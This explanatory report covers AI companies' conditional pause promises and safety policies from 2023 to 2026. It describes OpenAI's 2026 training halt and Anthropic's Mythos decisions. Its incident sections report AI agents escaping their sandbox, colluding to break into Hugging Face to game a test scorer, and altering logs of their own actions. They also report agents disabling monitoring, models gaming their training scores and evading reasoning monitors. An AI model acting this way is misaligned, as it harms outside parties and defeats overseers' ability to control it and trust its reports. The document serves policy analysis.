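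The third drawback of restraint is a surge in progress when it ends. If a pause stopped only large training runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving. At their recent combined rate of about tenfold a year, the first run after a two-year pause could have a hundred times the effective compute of the last run before the pause, and society would have no experience of the models in between. Carlsmith prefers safety standards that developers must meet at every new level of capability, with a practical way to get approval for the next level. That would let progress continue in smaller steps, but it depends on the international approval process that he finds very hard to design.

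## Promises to stop, from the 2023 open letter to company safety policies

Several AI companies have promised in writing to stop if their models become too dangerous, an attempt at the kind of brake Carlsmith wants. Most of these promises came after a failed attempt in 2023 to make every developer stop at once.

### The request for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI developers to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one.

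More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, also signed. Some of the early names were fake, because the letter had leaked before the Future of Life Institute was ready to check signatures. The Future of Life Institute (2023) also acknowledged that not all the real signatories fully agreed with the letter.

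Critics objected for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of AI thought the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected damage that companies were already doing. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause would benefit China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Altman had a point, but OpenAI was partly to blame. It had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could not have told which training runs the request covered.

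No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the company kept working on GPT-4. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it later reported outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter. That month seven companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House about testing and security, but did not agree to stop training any models.

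This is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to a proven danger, because the institute asked them to stop before anyone had found a catastrophic ability in a model. Many people working on the subject preferred a pause that depended on such a finding. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

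### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the open letter would have ended. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic later called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

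Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic needed security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to break. It could not use or release the model until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

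Anthropic planned to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the real danger. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one check would be at most four times past it at the next, which left a factor of 1.5 before the danger while staff ran the tests. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, frontier models grow by that much in about two months. If progress were ten times as fast, they would do so in six days.

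When a test gave a warning, Anthropic would take these steps:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, switch them on and carry on training.
2. If they were not, pause training and find out how dangerous the model was.
3. If the test had been too sensitive, write a better one before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training paused until the safeguards were in place.
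5. If the model had already passed that level, lock it away and consider deleting it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that to avoid a "race to the bottom" it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so that it could not use rivals as an excuse. It might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

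This promise was much more precise than the one the open letter had asked for, but Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could change the policy with its board's approval. Outsiders could complain about a change but could not prevent it.

### A proposal to pause together

Anthropic's promise left an obvious problem, which is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Alaga and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published a possible answer the same month. Their scheme has five steps:

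1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

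During a pause, the developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released, which they cannot do if anyone can download those models. They would stop publishing related research so that others could not easily reproduce the danger.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers comply. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

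The second and third versions could turn a race into a stag hunt, where developers can succeed by cooperating, since each would know that the others had agreed to stop too. But competitors who agree to withhold products may violate antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider one of the main obstacles. They think a shared auditor could avoid some of this legal risk. They also leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar to it. Rivals would argue over both questions when a pause was costing them most.

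### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say at what point the risks from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that point.

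This extended the conditional promise to most of the industry, but let each company choose its own limits and safeguards. The signatories did not agree to pause for one another's models, and the commitments carried no penalties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among the six missing.

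Such policies have nevertheless influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic notes that governments there have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But requiring a company to publish a framework does not by itself require it to include a promise to stop.

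### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic loosened several details before it changed the main promise. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer, which it no longer thought it could measure. In March 2025 it abandoned its 2023 promise to define the warning signs for each level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it put level-3 safeguards into use, it stopped requiring level-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, some of them plausible, and other revisions added requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

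Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, and in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

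- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. By the time a long laboratory trial on biological weapons was finished, for example, more powerful models were already available.
- Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

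The broader argument behind these is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

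The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

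In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company three months ahead would therefore have to delay for at most about three months. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, also has good safeguards. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

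Anthropic's policy requires no delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries pessimists most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. In April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause, though any company can do that without a policy.

The definition of "highly capable" also means that these promises take effect only around the start of an intelligence explosion, when a lead is most valuable. That point may be near, since METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition again to exclude cases in which progress is much faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace is steady or falling. Anthropic acknowledges that the start of dramatic self-improvement has been hard to define.

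### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google also let a rival's conduct affect their safeguards. In the 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions to this clause, but would judge for itself whether it had met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

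Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models built by Google DeepMind, allows Google to consider how well other public models are protected when it assesses whether it can release a model that people could misuse. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Similarly, it considers security against theft "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts it.

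| Company | How rivals can affect its safeguards | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A careless or equally advanced rival can cancel its duty to delay | The board and an oversight trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| OpenAI (2025 text) | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
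| Google DeepMind | It may count weaker safeguards on rival models when it judges misuse risk, and may accept security that matches theirs | Its own governance bodies must find the remaining risk acceptable |

These clauses have a sensible rationale, since withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from an unprotected one. This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control does further harm regardless of what other companies have released. Google seems to recognise part of this difference. It does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for judging whether a model that can do AI research is safe to deploy, although it still allows comparison with rivals for security.

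Google's framework also contains little about stopping training. For a model that can speed up AI research, Google requires safeguards before release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Only the security requirement applies to development, and Google can satisfy it by matching what others do.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted OpenAI's systems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

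### Whether a threshold has ever stopped a training run

For almost three years after Anthropic's first policy, no developer publicly reported stopping a training run because a model had reached a danger threshold. The closest test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model needed level-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not have to pause because it had those safeguards ready. They were mainly software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

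This partly counts in favour of the policy. Anthropic says it developed these safeguards to comply, and a threat to stop has worked if it makes a company prepare in time. But Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the episode does not show what it would do if complying meant losing months to a competitor.

The first known exception is OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026, which followed both a possible breach of its highest cyber threshold and the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had warned that the company had not worked out how to respond to a model at that level.

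### Broken promises or better ones

Pessimists can point out that Anthropic's promise lasted only until the company expected it to become expensive. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse, and in 2026 it made rivals' behaviour decisive. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises worthless. The timing supports their suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. (Crossing it would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, not an automatic pause, and Anthropic had already decided to publish a similar report.)

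The more charitable reading is that nobody could keep the old promise. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, and few outsiders would have noticed. Instead, it admitted that it would not stop alone. It also began to publish regular risk reports, which outsiders must review in some cases. The new promise resembles holding back if the other players do, which is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt.

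Which reading is right depends partly on whether a developer reduces the risk by stopping alone. Anthropic's argument matches Polborn's 2025 model, in which the developer with the loosest safety standards determines the risk for everyone. But if each developer's AI could cause a separate disaster, a developer that stops reduces the total risk. Anthropic replies that a developer that stops also loses the ability to do useful safety research. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a financial reason to believe it, because its revenue depends on staying at the frontier.

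The old promise might also have encouraged rivals to slow down, a benefit the new one mostly gives up. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A promise to wait only if everyone else is careful cannot start that process. But neither can a promise that rivals expect a company to abandon, and after February 2026 they have good reason to doubt the next one.

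The pessimistic view has been the better forecast of what companies would be willing to promise. All three companies now allow for rivals in their policies, and the one that had most firmly refused to do so changed its mind before any rival had forced it to choose. The charitable reading may explain why this was reasonable, but it doesn't give outsiders anything more to rely on. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge whether each developer's safeguards are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic decides whether its competitors are careful enough that it must wait, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they are not.

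## OpenAI's halt to training after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had attacked another company. Over the next six weeks, it stopped part of its training, continued the rest, and released a more capable model.

### The break-in and the missed chances to stop

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, agents left their closed environment, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data for other developers) and, according to OpenAI (2026), used four accounts on other services.

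About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published that August. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers, because they expected it to reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

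OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the test, but those on call advised that it could keep running. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared service, OpenAI took the service offline and tightened its controls. It resumed the tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face that same week.

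OpenAI's technical report also describes how slowly the company recognised its part in the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents three days later.

### What OpenAI stopped

Press reports differ on how much OpenAI halted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A later Axios article mentions a pause in only parts of OpenAI's frontier development. OpenAI's statements support the narrower version, describing several halts that began and ended at different times.

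| What OpenAI stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research that could run code or use internet tools | Immediately after the discovery | A limited version returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
| All work on the research model behind most of the attack | 23–25 July | No restart announced |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the break-in, no exact date | Two weeks later |
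| Work on Astra, an upcoming model, that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | Gradual, with many tasks still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No exact date, but before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No exact date | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI announced no halt to the main training that comes before it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller runs, other research and product work continued. Altman told the public to expect new models soon, since the slowdown would affect only later ones.

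Even if the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted only 39 days. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, which works out to about 28% in 39 days and about 9% in two weeks.

OpenAI had other reasons for the halt besides the break-in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy. That policy committed it to slowing development until it had better safeguards. Altman also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended. It is therefore hard to know whether the policy would have halted training without the break-in.

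OpenAI stressed that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on 19 July, agents running on another model in Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what had to change before the work could resume:

- Isolation. Models that run untrusted code need stronger barriers between them and the internet or other internal systems.
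- Monitoring. Other AI systems watch the reasoning and actions of the more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or they must pause the work.
- Alignment. OpenAI wants more evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the cost of running it. The company published no threshold for meeting the alignment condition and decided for itself when it had enough evidence. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which it evidently lacked in June.

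### Astra's release and the behaviour of rivals

The largest training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI built a new test, modelled on the break-in, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, tried to do so in 56% of trials run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, warns against concentrating on what would have prevented the last incident, since the next one may happen differently. He also noted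 in August that the market pointed to a September release for Astra, so the halt can't have delayed it much beyond what outsiders expected.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said on 14 August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It did so after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during outside security tests. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

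The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but OpenAI could not have learned this from Anthropic's public statements. A company's pause cannot persuade a rival to hold back too if the rival doesn't know about it. Anthropic released two new models on 1 September, two days before Astra's release.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" and listed reasons other than caution that cynics might suspect, including a shortage of computing capacity and a wish to control spending before going public. OpenAI's detailed account of its security work makes these unlikely to be the whole explanation, but outsiders could not check how much training the company had given up.

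### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

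The suit also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring was one of the main conditions for restarting training. If these were the monitors required for the restart, OpenAI resumed training before they were dependable.

A successful suit would make carelessness less profitable, which is the kind of pressure Askell and colleagues thought AI companies lacked. But the suit came four months after the break-in, when Astra had already been on the market for ten weeks. It also relies partly on what OpenAI chose to disclose, so other developers may conclude they should disclose less. Wijk and colleagues similarly feared that their own report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

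### The model Anthropic did not release

Anthropic had shown a different kind of restraint that spring. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic said such models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that only a closed network of partners got access.

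When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 almost five months later, on 1 September, still only approved partners could use it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then other customers could use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against cyber misuse that Mythos 5 lacks.

Anthropic kept using Mythos itself. Its researchers were already working with Mythos Preview in March, and the company later trained successors. Keeping the model from the public may have protected software users while defenders fixed flaws, but it did not slow Anthropic's own research. Serving few customers may even leave more chips free for that work.

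Anthropic at least acted before Mythos had harmed any outsiders, though it had seen warning signs. Earlier versions had escaped a restricted environment and posted about the escape on public websites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training that spring without a public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its scoring. In April it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. Training did not stop, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the faults, because models that learn to cheat are also worse products.

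### What the companies gave up

AI developers have sometimes held back. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and accepted a lasting increase in costs, while Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4–15 million.

But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the pause the act of a "rational microeconomic actor", because nobody wants to train models that hack their own containers and expose their maker to lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Mowshowitz accepts that self-interest played a large part but still gives OpenAI some credit, since a company that won't make a small sacrifice to pause is unlikely to make a large one.

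The summer's events are therefore weak evidence of how developers would act in the harder case, in which a model works well for its developer, most of the danger falls on other people, and a rival is catching up. OpenAI's halt was too short, and Anthropic's partial pause came too close to it in time, to show what either company would do if holding back meant losing its place at the frontier.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdowns a good first step (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wants predictable pauses that outsiders can verify, and he thinks both companies still lack serious preventive controls.

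### Waiting for an incident when progress is faster

OpenAI's agents first got round its internet restrictions on 26 May, and the alert that finally led to a halt came 54 days later, on 19 July. If AI progress were ten times as fast, 54 days would bring as much progress as about a year and a half does today. By the time the company reacted, it might be running far more capable models than the ones that caused the first warning.

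A two-week pause would also give up as much progress as a 20-week pause does now, and a 39-day pause as much as a 13-month one. A developer would have more reason to stop, but it would fall further behind any rivals that carried on.

Automatic monitoring could solve part of this problem. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting trouble, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if AI progress were ten times faster, that hour would bring only as much progress as ten hours do today. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It wants severe alerts to eventually shut work down automatically.

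Repairs are harder to speed up. OpenAI needed weeks to rebuild its systems and gather evidence about its models' behaviour. It expects AI to do most of its security work soon, but that would help only if it can trust that AI. Monitoring can also undermine itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, asked whether cutting off runs in which a model misbehaves would train models to fool the monitor. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

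A company that waits for an incident before halting training also depends on that incident being noticeable and not too harmful. In July, the agents crashed a shared service and attacked a company that detected them, but more capable agents might be harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last.

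A developer could instead stop because of test results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The closest it has come to doing so without an incident was on 7 August, when it paused some work on Astra because of what the model could do in tests. It had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents 18 days earlier, and it released Astra 27 days after the pause began.

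## The 2026 call for a common brake and governments' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training that summer on their own terms. Over the same months, their leaders and employees called for a way to slow all frontier developers at once, which neither company could provide alone.

### What the insiders asked for

Anthropic went first, on 4 June, in the essay that also described how much of its research Claude was doing. It wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if there were a reliable way to check compliance and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

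Anthropic wanted the ability to pause, and described what it expected to do under conditions that did not yet exist. This was weaker than the call for an industrywide pause that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Anthropic had little enthusiasm for stopping alone. It wrote that any company could do so immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. It had used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally.

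In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

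The signatories' only request was that the US government back an international effort to build the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request didn't commit anyone to slowing down, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could sign it.

Some added personal comments that went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on slowing the race together. Sutskever warned that the plan would work only if it were international and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

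Sam Altman also supported the idea. According to Axios, he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

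He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had common safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI. He said OpenAI was working towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he did not endorse a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively.

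Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

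That weekend Amodei published his own essay calling for slower progress. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

### What a verifiable slowdown needs

Anthropic said an agreement to pause must settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each developer would also need a way to tell whether the others had really stopped.

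The trigger for a common brake could be a dangerous ability or a certain rate of progress. *Pacing the Frontier* is mainly about the rate, which is hard to measure. METR's analyses at Anthropic, for example, ranged from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. If the trigger were a doubling of the pace, companies could argue for months about whether anyone had reached it.

A slowdown with no condition for lifting it would last until the participants lost patience. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August without publishing how much evidence of alignment was enough. A company that has stopped alone can do that, but rivals who had stopped together would want to know the threshold in advance.

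The adjudicator would have to apply both conditions to companies that each had a commercial reason to dispute the result. It would probably need access to each company's unreleased models, and the companies would worry about their secrets reaching one another.

Hidden training may be the hardest problem. Anthropic pointed out that training runs use general-purpose inputs and are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. It cited the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that verification can work, but noted that such verification systems took decades to build.

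A developer that secretly breaks an agreement gains less if the others have agreed to slow down than if they have agreed to pause. If it continues at today's pace for six months, it gains six months of progress on developers that have stopped, but only three on developers that have halved their pace. But cheating is harder to detect under a slowdown, because everyone is still allowed to train and inspectors have to judge how much better each new model is, whereas under a complete pause any large training run would be a breach.

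Faster research would leave inspectors much less time to catch cheating. If progress were ten times as fast, the developer that cheated on the pacing agreement would gain two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Inspectors would have to catch it within about 18 days to limit its gain to three months.

But even imperfect inspections could give developers enough confidence in each other to hold back, unless losing the race would be very bad for them. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of disaster, a developer did best to hold back if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to do the same.

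### Washington's answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". On that view, only near-certainty about China's behaviour would justify a halt.

The administration was more willing to vet models. After Anthropic disclosed in April what Mythos could do, the White House took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as "industry gatekeeper". Vetting models before release can protect the public from dangerous products, but it would not slow an intelligence explosion, which depends on how companies use their models internally.

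On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The six were Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

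- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

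The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the summit followed suggestions from technology bosses to slow frontier development. The commitments set no limit on the pace of that development. An auditor could report that a company's controls were failing, but the accord does not require the company to stop training while it repairs them.

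The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, an internal team offers little protection unless someone can force executives to listen to it.

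The accord could still become useful if the companies all hired the same auditor and agreed to pause together whenever a model failed its tests, as Alaga and Schuett had suggested. The accord does not require them to do this.

### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments were already discussing AI in May, when Trump visited Beijing. According to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said then that they would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that China wanted to talk because of this lead.

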